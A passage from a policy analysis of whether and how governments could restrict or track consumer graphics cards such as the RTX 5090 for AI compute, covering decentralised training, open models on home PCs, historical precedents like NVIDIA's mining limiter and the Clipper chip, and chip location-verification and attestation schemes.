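For comparison, Epoch AI estimated at the end of December 2025 that Anthropic's data centre in New Carlisle, one of the world's largest, held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. On the middle assumption, all the RTX 5090s sold worldwide in a year would add up to between two-thirds and four-thirds of that total.

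No buyer could get all the cards. Someone who bought a tenth of them, for about $470 million at the September shop price, would have the equivalent of 20,000 to 40,000 H100s, or 7% to 13% of New Carlisle's computing power. The world's total AI computing power at the time was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s.

These figures make the gaming cards look better than they are because they count only arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares hardware for running models by memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. A pool of RTX 5090s would presumably score worse on such an index because the cards lack NVLink.

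### The case for exempting gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware safeguards, consider what an international agreement on AI chips should cover. Under their proposal, the most powerful data-centre chips would each carry a second processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or block forbidden uses. They conclude that gaming cards could probably "simply be exempted", as long as governments make some effort to limit the cards' usefulness in big clusters and stop any single buyer from stockpiling them. The argument has five premises:

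1. Training models that are very powerful for their time across large numbers of home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible", so governments can concentrate on data centres.
2. States and large companies would not build big clusters of gaming cards, because intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would soon notice.
3. There are probably too few gaming cards for a dangerous stockpile, and a buyer becomes more conspicuous as its share of the supply grows.
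4. Malicious people could still fine-tune and run models on a few cards, but they would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models, which the hardware safeguards would protect.
5. If even small amounts of computing power proved dangerous, restricting new cards would hardly help, because governments could not recall the cards people already own.

Aarne and Petrie infer that the administrative burden of restricting gaming cards, and the harm to trade and access to computing, would outweigh the gain in security. This inference also depends on their goal, which is to govern the most powerful models at any given time rather than keep a fixed level of capability out of everyone's hands. They expect that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use the lead to develop defences.

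The conversion above supports Aarne and Petrie's claim about numbers, at least for frontier training. They cite IAPS for that claim, although IAPS concluded that a stockpile could be used to develop "significant AI capabilities". The two reports are compatible only because Aarne and Petrie compare the stockpile with the frontier. Their argument is less reassuring to someone worried about GPT-4-scale training in the wrong hands.

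Detection similarly depends on scale. The 1.1 million cards needed for a late-2025 frontier run would draw over 600 megawatts, before counting servers and cooling. The 40,000 cards needed for a GPT-4-scale run would draw about 23 megawatts, which is still an industrial load but much less unusual. Aarne and Petrie also assume an agreement that lets inspectors enter data centres. No such agreement exists, and American officials have limited freedom to investigate in China, where the IAPS scenario places the stockpile.

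### Training over ordinary internet connections

The premise about home computers has been tested most directly, because several groups now train models over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from large companies spreading one training run over several of their own sites. Companies do that partly because it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Their chips remain in large, known buildings, so only training by the looser groups is relevant to gaming cards.

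The obvious difficulty is bandwidth. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step. Epoch AI calculated that for a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion weights, each exchange would take eight days over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last some 5,000 years.

Researchers have reduced the traffic in two main ways. Each participant can take many training steps alone before comparing results with the others, and can then send a compressed summary. In the Covenant-72B run, participants trained for 30 steps at a time. From every block of 4,096 corrections they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position, and saved the remainder for later rounds. The saving compared with sending everything at 32 bits is

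$$\frac{4096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} \approx 146$$

Each round took 20 minutes of computing and only 70 seconds of communication, even with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored somewhat lower than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests, including two of common-sense reasoning.

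Covenant-72B was trained on data-centre GPUs, not gaming cards. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to bring at least eight B200s, because each participant had to hold a full copy of the model and the data structures used to train it. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, which means around 135 B200s if each brought the minimum. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, used up to 112 H100s. These projects show that training can work over connections not much faster than a good home line, but they provide little evidence about training on home computers.

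Another approach gives each participant only part of the model, so a card with little memory can join. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis has trained a 7.5-billion-weight model this way on a volunteer network. Pluralis claims in *Decentralized Training Looms* that "no core technical blocker" prevents decentralised training. It has a commercial interest in people believing that, but Epoch AI largely agrees and thinks training over the internet is technically feasible even at frontier scale.

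Epoch AI's doubts are about the amount of compute. Before Covenant-72B, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. Covenant-72B used eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but that is about a fortieth of the compute used for GPT-4-generation models and less than a thousandth of the most used for any model as of late 2025.

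Internet training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in roughly five years, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein-simulation project Folding@home, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Running at that rate for 100 days would be enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. To go much further, organisers would need something closer to the Bitcoin network, which has roughly $30 billion of equipment.

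Adding participants also makes training less efficient. In one set of experiments, going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run of the same quality. Nobody has tested anywhere near that many participants, so the actual loss of efficiency could be quite different.

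Aarne and Petrie's "unlikely to ever be feasible" therefore looks too strong as an engineering claim. Their governance argument depends only on the weaker claim that home computers won't train models near the frontier, which the evidence supports for the rest of this decade. But regulators may still worry about models well behind the frontier. Epoch AI points out that training over the internet limits what governments can achieve by regulating large data centres alone.

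Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning may suit scattered hardware better than pre-training does. In this method, a model attempts many problems and then learns from the attempts that scored well. Most of the computation goes into running the model, which participants can do separately. One such project, INTELLECT-2, used over 800 machines to improve an existing model of 32 billion weights. Epoch AI doesn't say how many of those machines had gaming cards.

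### Open models on home hardware

Individuals don't need to train a powerful model if a company releases one they can download. In 2025 Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best downloadable models that fit on one RTX 5090. These models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less on several measures, including difficult science questions and people's votes between competing answers. If the lag is the same in late 2026, a gaming PC can run models comparable to the best of about a year earlier.

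Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. One card also serves only one or a few users at a reasonable speed. A company serving a million people would still need a data centre, as would a criminal group running thousands of copies of a strong model at once.

This evidence most weakens Aarne and Petrie's argument as applied to the present. They expect malicious users to have computing power but no powerful model to use it on. That reasoning works if developers keep the weights of dangerous models secret and hardware safeguards prevent theft. But developers now publish strong models, and anyone with a suitable card can fine-tune them, including to undo some of the safety training. Tracking the card wouldn't help, because its owner bought it legally and may never move it. Regulators who want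 to keep a particular capability off home computers would do better to deal with the developer before it publishes the weights, because afterwards they would have to deal with millions of card owners.

The point about existing cards is stronger. A rule for new cards would take years to reach most of the installed base, and the old cards become more capable in the meantime as developers improve small models. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk in which Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026. He called the estimate conservative. This is one speaker's forecast, but if he is roughly right, cards bought in 2025 will run such models regardless of any restriction on new hardware.

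Some campaigners reject exemptions based on what is risky today. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes making it illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. The page argues that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's projects, while one set too high could kill everyone, so nobody should try to find out exactly where the danger starts.

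Ordinary gamers with one card, or even three, would be far below even this limit. Eight H100s have the peak throughput of 19 RTX 5090s at 8 bits or 38 at 16 bits, which would cost $95,000 or $190,000 at the September price. Enforcing the limit is harder because it requires knowing how many cards each person owns.

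## Earlier limits and identifiers built into consumer hardware

A restriction built into a graphics card works even if nobody knows how many cards a person owns. NVIDIA tried one in 2021 to halve the speed at which new gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency ether. It is the closest precedent for policing graphics cards through their design, but it involved no identifier and no outside access. The best-known precedents for those two features are a pair of chips from the 1990s.

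### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Until September 2022, the Ethereum network paid miners in ether for doing calculations that secured its records. A miner's computer guessed at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and its hash rate, the number of guesses per second, determined how much it earned. Graphics cards did this well, so whenever the price of ether rose, miners bought cards that gamers wanted.

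NVIDIA had already been through one cryptocurrency mining boom without being able to measure it. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017, and NVIDIA's sales staff, particularly in China, reported that miners were buying gaming cards. NVIDIA could count the processors it made only for mining, but it could not track which gaming cards went to miners, so its staff had to estimate the number from assumptions. Without admitting or denying the findings, NVIDIA paid $5.5 million for failing to tell investors how much mining had contributed to its growth.

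When mining boomed again, NVIDIA added a technical limit. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an NVIDIA spokesman, who described a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware that would prevent anyone from removing the limit. The detection happened on the owner's computer, and neither source describes any report to NVIDIA.

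NVIDIA said it wanted to get cards to gamers. It launched CMP, a line of mining processors, on the same day. These had no display outputs, so miners could not resell them to gamers after a crash, which probably suited NVIDIA too. The SEC found that in 2017 NVIDIA's managers had wanted to capture demand from miners while protecting the gaming business from it.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. In May, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* announced that NVIDIA was extending the limit on Ethereum mining to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" on the box. Cards people already owned kept their full speed, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* lists no limited version of the top model, the RTX 3090. By the quarter that ended in January 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming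 cards NVIDIA shipped from that generation had the limit, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* (2022).

The limit lost its effect in stages:

- **March 2021.** NVIDIA itself released a developer driver that removed the limit from some RTX 3060s. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that a later driver restored it.
- **August 2021.** NiceHash, a mining-software company, announced that its program could reach 70% of a card's full mining speed.
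- **7 May 2022.** NiceHash announced that it could reach 100%, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* mentions two exceptions, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080, and an independent test that confirmed the result.
- **October 2022.** NVIDIA released a driver without the limit.

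By the last of these dates the limit had no purpose, because Ethereum had switched on 15 September 2022 to a method of securing its records that needs no mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the October driver on an RTX 3080 Ti with Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that uses nearly the same algorithm. The hash rate rose from 75 million to 103 million hashes per second. The limit was meant to halve the rate, but the old rate was 73% of the new one, so the mining program had probably already been recovering some of the lost speed.

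The limit probably did little for gamers while it lasted. Sales of the CMP fell from an average of about $210 million a quarter in the first half of NVIDIA's fiscal year to $105 million in the three months to October 2021, when ether was climbing towards its record price, and to $24 million in the next quarter. If the limit had pushed miners towards the CMP, sales should have held up as long as mining paid well. Miners may have preferred gaming cards because they could resell them, or they may have stopped investing because they expected Ethereum's switch. NVIDIA couldn't tell which, since it still had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.

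The market seems to have lowered graphics card prices more than the limiter did. The Block reported that prices had been falling since at least the beginning of 2022. The return of full mining speed in May should have made the cards more attractive to miners, yet Cao's *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to ‘lowest level’* describes prices plunging in the two months before Ethereum's switch. They had already been falling after a Chinese crackdown on Bitcoin and a slump in cryptocurrencies.

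Miners are also unusually easy to discourage, because they buy a card to make money. The time a card takes to pay for itself is

$$T = \frac{P}{R - E}$$

where P is its price, R the daily income from mining and E the daily cost of electricity. Suppose a $700 card earns $6 a day and uses $1 of electricity. It pays for itself in 140 days at full speed and in 350 days at half speed, if the electricity cost stays the same. At 70% of full speed, it takes 219 days. A laboratory that buys gaming cards because it can't get better chips doesn't do this calculation. It may accept a card at half speed and buy twice as many.

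The limiter shows that a manufacturer can put a restriction into millions of cards without collecting data about their owners or slowing down their games. But this was possible because Ethereum mining was one published algorithm that no game needed. AI training uses the same matrix multiplication as the neural networks in games, so a detector that caught much of it would probably slow some games too. The limiter is also no guide to location checks, because it restricted mining in the same way wherever the card was.

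### The licence that bans data centres

Around the end of 2017, NVIDIA added a clause to its driver licence that prohibited "datacenter deployment" of the software for its GeForce and Titan cards but made an exception for blockchain processing, which permitted mining. The exact date is uncertain. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on computer maker Lambda's forum, dates the change to 30 November, while The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) reports that a cached copy of the licence from 31 December did not yet contain the clause.

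The clause covers the driver because NVIDIA sells the card outright but only licenses the software. The license still gives the company a good deal of power, since a card can't reach its full performance without NVIDIA's driver.

NVIDIA told The Register that it had never designed gaming cards for the heat and round-the-clock operation of server racks. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reported that many people suspected the ban was meant to protect sales of NVIDIA's server cards. At the time, a GTX 1080 Ti cost $699 and a Tesla V100 over $9,000, about thirteen times as much. Both motives may have been real, but concern about heat doesn't explain why NVIDIA exempted miners, who ran racks of cards day and night.

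NVIDIA did not define a data centre in the licence. Its spokesman conceded that there were many types and described typical ones as large deployments, often in racks of servers, that give many users access to GPUs at all times. The company did not intend to stop researchers working on a smaller scale. When somebody reported a breach, it would talk to the user and look for a solution case by case. There seems to be no public record of NVIDIA suing anyone over the clause, although it may have settled disputes privately.

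NVIDIA dropped the exception for blockchain in the February 2025 version of the licence, though an older NVIDIA licence with the exception was still online in July 2026. Users must now provide "reasonably requested information" to verify their compliance. If they break the terms, the licence ends automatically and they must destroy their copies of the driver. These powers are useful only once NVIDIA suspects a particular user.

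Under the 2025 licence, NVIDIA also collects a little telemetry when someone installs the driver on Windows. The data may include the model of the GPU and processor and the operating system. The clause doesn't mention Linux, the usual system in data centres, so this collection would miss most of the machines the ban covers.

The ban seems to deter companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Aarne and Petrie observe that major companies don't take advantage of gaming cards' lower prices, for a mix of legal and practical reasons. The ban is much less effective on others. IAPS thinks Chinese users are probably running small and moderate AI workloads on gaming cards.

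The clause is poorly suited to export enforcement because it restricts data center use, wherever the card is located. It prohibits running a thousand gaming cards in an Ohio data center but doesn't cover a smuggled card used in a Shenzhen bedroom. NVIDIA also wrote the clause to protect its own business, so it has little reason to pursue a buyer to whom it could never sell a server card.

### Missing links and slower arithmetic

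NVIDIA also separates its products by leaving out or slowing down functions that games hardly use. An early example was double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which physicists and weather forecasters often need. Computing's *Nvidia licensing kills off Geforce for data centres* and bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* both report that NVIDIA artificially limited it on gaming cards. The Register lists about 7 trillion double-precision operations per second for the V100 and 0.355 trillion for the GTX 1080 Ti, a twentyfold gap.

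This limit became ineffective without anyone breaking it. Machine learning works well with much less precise numbers, so when demand shifted towards it, companies began filling data centres with gaming cards. NVIDIA responded with the licence clause. A limit on the arithmetic that AI developers use today could become ineffective in the same way if they change their methods.

NVIDIA's newer gaming cards have a restriction that targets AI more directly. Training usually adds up the products of 16-bit numbers in a 32-bit total, because rounding errors would otherwise build up. Gaming cards do this at half the speed they reach with a 16-bit total. The L40S, the server card that uses the same chip as the RTX 4090, doesn't have this limit. It has 11% more arithmetic units, but NVIDIA rates it at 362 trillion operations per second for this work, compared with 165 trillion for the RTX 4090.

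The removal of chip-to-chip links is easier to see. The RTX 3090, from 2020, had an NVLink connector that could join two cards. NVIDIA left it off the RTX 4090 two years later, and the RTX 5090 doesn't have it either. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said in 2022 that engineers had used the space on the chip for more AI processing. That may well be true, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary engineering choice.

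These limits have lasted better than the one on mining. Software can't add a missing connector, and there seems to be no public method for restoring the full 16-bit rate. Gamers also lose very little. The limits make a good case for policing without telemetry if the goal is to make large clusters less attractive, but they don't prevent anyone from running a finished model on a single card.

IAPS wants GPU makers to look for ways to make gaming cards still more distinct from data-centre products. Aarne and Petrie go further, suggesting that governments give makers a reason to sell most consumer chips in restricted devices, such as game consoles, that make it hard to run arbitrary software. They mention a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking as a possible incentive. Stockpilers would then have fewer useful chips to buy, and other buyers would lose little if most of them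 need only a limited range of functions.

A tax on fast networking would hardly affect GeForce cards, since Nvidia has already dropped NVLink from the line, but a tax on generality would affect all of them. Much of the reason to buy a gaming PC is that people can use the same card to edit video, modify games and run their own AI models. A small tax might not change their minds, while a large one would fall on millions of people who pose no risk.

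Sony's PlayStation 3 shows both why a government might want closed devices and what happens when a company closes one after selling it. Early models let owners install Linux, and the US Air Force built a supercomputer from more than 1,700 of them. In 2010 Sony removed the Linux option through a software update, citing security. Owners who declined the update lost access to Sony's online gaming service. Some owners sued, and Sony eventually settled. A maker can avoid that dispute by restricting only new products, as NVIDIA did with its mining limit, but the older ones remain unrestricted.

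### A serial number in the Pentium III

None of these restrictions identifies an individual card. In January 1999, Intel announced that each Pentium III processor would contain a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel wanted the number to let online shops check which computer a customer was using and let companies keep track of their machines.

Privacy groups objected within days. A website could persuade a visitor to run a small program that read the number and sent it back. Two sites that did this could combine their records on the same person even if neither knew the person's name. Users could not delete the number as they could a cookie, a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the campaign group Junkbusters called for a boycott, and other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection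 agency.

Intel quickly offered a program that would keep the number switched off unless the owner turned it on. But in February the German magazine *c't* reported that software could switch it back on without the owner's knowledge. Many PC makers disabled the number in the computer's firmware, which was harder to reverse. That November an advisory panel of the European Parliament asked members to consider legal measures to keep such chips out of Europeans' computers. In April 2000 Intel confirmed that its next generation of processors would not have the number.

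The Pentium III serial number had only some of the features that make telemetry intrusive. It was persistent and could reach third parties, but no law required anyone to send it, and owners could turn it off, though not reliably. It also contained no information about where a computer was or what it was doing. People still objected to it, so even a bare identifier in a gaming card may be controversial.

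The ability to read a serial number remotely seems to have mattered more than the number's existence. Graphics cards have long had serial numbers on their labels, which web pages cannot read, and MSI used them to trace RTX 5090s in China without any noticeable protest from gamers. Public attitudes may also have softened since 1999, as many people now own phones and computers that contain cryptographic identity keys.

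The number would have been weak evidence against a smuggler. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out at the time that a website could not tell whether the software on a visitor's computer was reporting the real number, so somebody with something to hide could send a false one. The case is therefore better evidence of how the public reacts to identifiers than of how well a cryptographic identity would work.

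Intel also risked losing customers to AMD, which sold comparable processors without a serial number. Gamers who disliked an identifier in an NVIDIA card would have fewer high-end alternatives, and if a law required identifiers from every manufacturer, they could not buy a new card without one.

### The Clipper chip and its spare key

Clipper went much further than the Pentium III, because it was meant to let the police listen to conversations. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, designed it. The FBI wanted it because cheap encryption could make wiretaps useless.

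Every chip contained its own permanent key. The government would keep a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other at the Treasury, an arrangement known as key escrow. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary session key. The sending chip then transmitted an extra block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field:

$$\text{LEAF} = E_F\big(E_U(K),\ \text{ID},\ \text{checksum}\big)$$

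K is the session key, U is the chip's own key, F is a key common to all Clipper chips, and E stands for encryption with the key in the subscript. Police with legal authority to tap the line would use F to decrypt the block and read the chip's ID. They would then obtain both halves of U, use them to recover K, and decrypt the call.

To stop people from sending a false block, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the checksum was right. The checksum had only 16 bits, however, which gives

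$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. On his prototype equipment this took about 40 minutes on average, too slow for most telephone calls but practicable for stored messages. The message kept its strong encryption, and the police could no longer recover the key.

The flaw Blaze found in Clipper harmed the police rather than the user. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses Clipper as an argument against remote controls in GPUs, but mentions only flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software. Blaze's finding is at least as relevant to chip tracking, because the flaw let determined evaders avoid wiretaps while users who followed the rules stayed open to them. The NSA had kept the encryption algorithm secret, and outsiders had little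 chance to examine the system before the government adopted it. Aarne and Petrie favour open design and outside review for hardware safeguards on AI chips, partly because people have suspected the NSA of weakening other encryption standards.

Clipper would probably have failed even without the flaw. Private buyers didn't have to use it, and in a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed it after hearing what it did. AT&T sold a telephone with the chip, but the government was the main customer. Foreign buyers didn't want the US government to have a copy of their keys, and anyone with a computer could get free encryption software without escrow. By 1996 Clipper was defunct, and the government had moved on to other escrow proposals.

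The comparison between Clipper and graphics cards is weakest on what officials could learn. Clipper gave them a way to listen to what people said, whereas a location check would show them roughly where a chip was, which is a much smaller intrusion. A system that reported which programs a card was running would be closer to Clipper.

The other large difference is the availability of substitutes. Clipper's opponents could copy encryption software for free, so a voluntary chip with a spare key had little chance. A graphics card such as the RTX 5090 can't be copied like software, so if governments required a tracking function in every new high-end card, buyers who wanted to avoid it would need an older card or one from a manufacturer outside those governments' reach.

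## Designs and tests of chip tracking

How much a tracking function would reveal depends on its design. The simplest is a list of buyers, and the most intrusive is a chip that stops working without regular permission. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes 20 mechanisms and rates each as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative. The catalogue concerns powerful AI chips, most of them in data centres, so a near-term rating doesn't mean a mechanism would soon work in people's homes.

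Five kinds of mechanism could apply to gaming cards. The table lists them roughly from least to most revealing.

| Mechanism | Data sent | Recipient | Hardware needed | Cards already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales registry | Serial number and buyer's details, from the seller | Manufacturer or government | None | Only if owners register them |
| Location verification | Signed reply to a challenge | Servers at known places | Secret key inside the chip | Only if they have a usable key |
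| Remote attestation | Signed identity and firmware record | Manufacturer or another verifier | Secret key and protected start-up | Only if they have both |
| Workload measurement | Answers to timed puzzles, or a count of operations | Regulator or its contractor | None for puzzles, new circuits for a reliable count | Puzzles only |
| Renewable licence | Renewal request, plus any data the authority demands | Licensing authority | Circuits that slow or stop the chip | Only through software |

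A licence comes last because the authority can make its renewal depend on any of the other data, and can disable the card if the owner refuses to provide them.

### A registry of sales

In a registry, the manufacturer records an identifier for each card and every seller adds the next holder, so the card itself doesn't send any data. Ansari compares this to the way inspectors account for nuclear material, and rates a registry of advanced AI chips as near-term. Governments can already search customs data for suspicious trade routes without information about individual owners.

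A registry is most useful when an official has the card. If customs officers open a crate of RTX 5090s, they can look up the last recorded buyer of each one, much as MSI did with its serial numbers. But they have to find the crate first, and a smuggler can swap the labels. One possible remedy for swapped labels is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Ansari notes that it needs more research on security and feasibility.

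The list would be sensitive because burglars could use it to find the names and addresses of people who own expensive cards. Sastry and colleagues also warned that oppressive officials could misuse chip registries.

### How a reply time limits distance

The leading proposal for location verification uses the time a message takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
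2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which establishes which chip replied.
4. The server converts the reply time into a maximum distance.

A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and it has to make the journey twice. If t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

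$$d_{\max} = 200 \times \frac{t}{2} = 100\,t$$

A reply that takes 1 ms therefore means that the chip is at most 100 km away if the signal travels through fibre. The strict limit is 150 km, because radio signals travel faster than light in fibre. The chip will usually be much closer than either limit, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay.

A quick reply proves that a chip is near, because its owner can't make a signal travel faster than light, but a slow reply proves very little, because the owner can delay it. Erich Grunewald, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Officials could confirm that it was no further away than its intended buyer, but they would not learn its exact position.

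El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares chip tracking to Apple's Find My service, which makes it sound much more precise than it is. Satellite navigation would be more exact, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals often can't get through data centre walls and that people can fake them.

A data centre usually has a fast connection, and a landmark can be in the same city. A home connection may add 20 ms of delay, which loosens the limit on the card's distance by 2,000 km. Suppose a gamer in Singapore lives 10 km from a landmark. The distance accounts for 0.1 ms of the delay and the broadband for 20 ms, so the test can show only that the card is within 2,010 km of the landmark, a radius that just reaches Hainan, an island province of China.

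The server could subtract 20 ms as a typical broadband delay, but then a card on a connection with only 2 ms of delay could be 1,800 km further away than the server calculated. Each millisecond of uncertainty about how long the chip takes to sign adds another 100 km of uncertainty about its distance. Landmarks in several directions can narrow the area, but they don't remove a delay in the owner's connection, because that delay affects every reply.

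### CSET's assessment and the argument over feasibility

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which set out the delay-based proposal in 2024, estimated that a software-only system for AI chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Ansari, the system would need several dozen landmark servers. Spread over 150 million gaming cards, $1 million is less than a cent per card. With that many cards, though, the servers would probably cost less than helping owners whose cards failed the check and investigating suspicious cases.

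In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a more cautious assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*. It compared methods by their accuracy, their security, and whether officials could verify the result and repeat the check. Timed pings and physical inspections did best, ahead of other ways of locating a chip, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. CSET expects pings to be more cost-effective than inspections in the long run, as the number of chips grows. It favours using both, with inspectors following up leads from the pings.

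CSET concluded that such a system was possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also found significant shortcomings that limit the system's overall value, and it thought policymakers had not considered them enough.

CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require a particular one. A single body should then be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes hands several times. An independent organisation certified by BIS should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

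These recommendations are hard to apply to gaming cards, which have no official intended location. A data-centre GPU, by contrast, may have a licence that names its site. The responsible body would have to record at least a country for every gaming card and update the record whenever an owner emigrated with the card or sold it abroad.

The technical feasibility of tracking even data-centre GPUs became a political dispute in 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm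 his account. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls ping-based checks proven technology.

A chip's location also doesn't show who controls it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This matters less for smuggled gaming cards, where the main question is which country the card is in, but the distance limit is also weakest for those cards.

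### Remote attestation and NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Remote attestation adds a check on the chip's software. The chip measures its firmware and settings, signs the measurements with its secret key and sends them to a verifier, which compares them with the expected values. The result shows which chip replied and whether anybody has altered its firmware, but not what the owner is using the chip for.

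NVIDIA offers this in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as opt-in software that customers would install themselves. The program on the customer's machine is open source and can't change the machine's configuration. It sends data on power use, temperature, errors, networking and GPU utilization to NVIDIA's cloud service. Attestation runs daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, while the older Hopper GPUs get only the monitoring.

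When it announced the service, NVIDIA said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. But TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that, according to an NVIDIA official, the software could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* called it unlikely that such a method could locate a GPU more precisely than its country. NVIDIA's statement and the official's can both be true, since the delay measurement uses software and an ordinary network connection rather than a tracking device.

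NVIDIA later required cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to install the service, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese summary of a December 2026 report by The Register. Their GPUs will send NVIDIA signed readings, including network delays. NVIDIA and BIS can use these to check that the GPUs are still at the site named on the export licence.

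An opt-in service became a condition of doing business for one group of customers in about a year. Gamers who fear that voluntary reporting might become compulsory can point to this example. But these companies have contracts with NVIDIA and engineers who can install the software, unlike somebody who bought a second-hand RTX 4090.

Fleet Intelligence doesn't support gaming cards. The RTX 5090 belongs to the Blackwell generation and shares its chip with professional cards, so it may already contain some of the necessary circuits. Whether NVIDIA could make them usable through an update is unclear. Some of its security features also depend on the rest of the computer. NVIDIA's protected mode for eight H100 or H200 GPUs, for instance, requires a processor with security functions that AMD and Intel put in server chips. (Ansari was therefore behind the times in writing that such protection did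 not yet cover several GPUs at once.)

The security of attestation depends on keeping the key secret and the firmware unmodified. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of processors, and NVIDIA doesn't claim to defend against advanced physical attacks. Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leaves evidence when a government tampers with chips. For gaming cards, the worst case is probably a software flaw that anyone can exploit, because an expensive laboratory attack on each card would use up the savings that make smuggling attractive.

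### Measuring what a card is doing

Counting a GPU's operations is one way to learn what it is doing. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner. A trustworthy meter would need new circuits. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these circuits, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have them.

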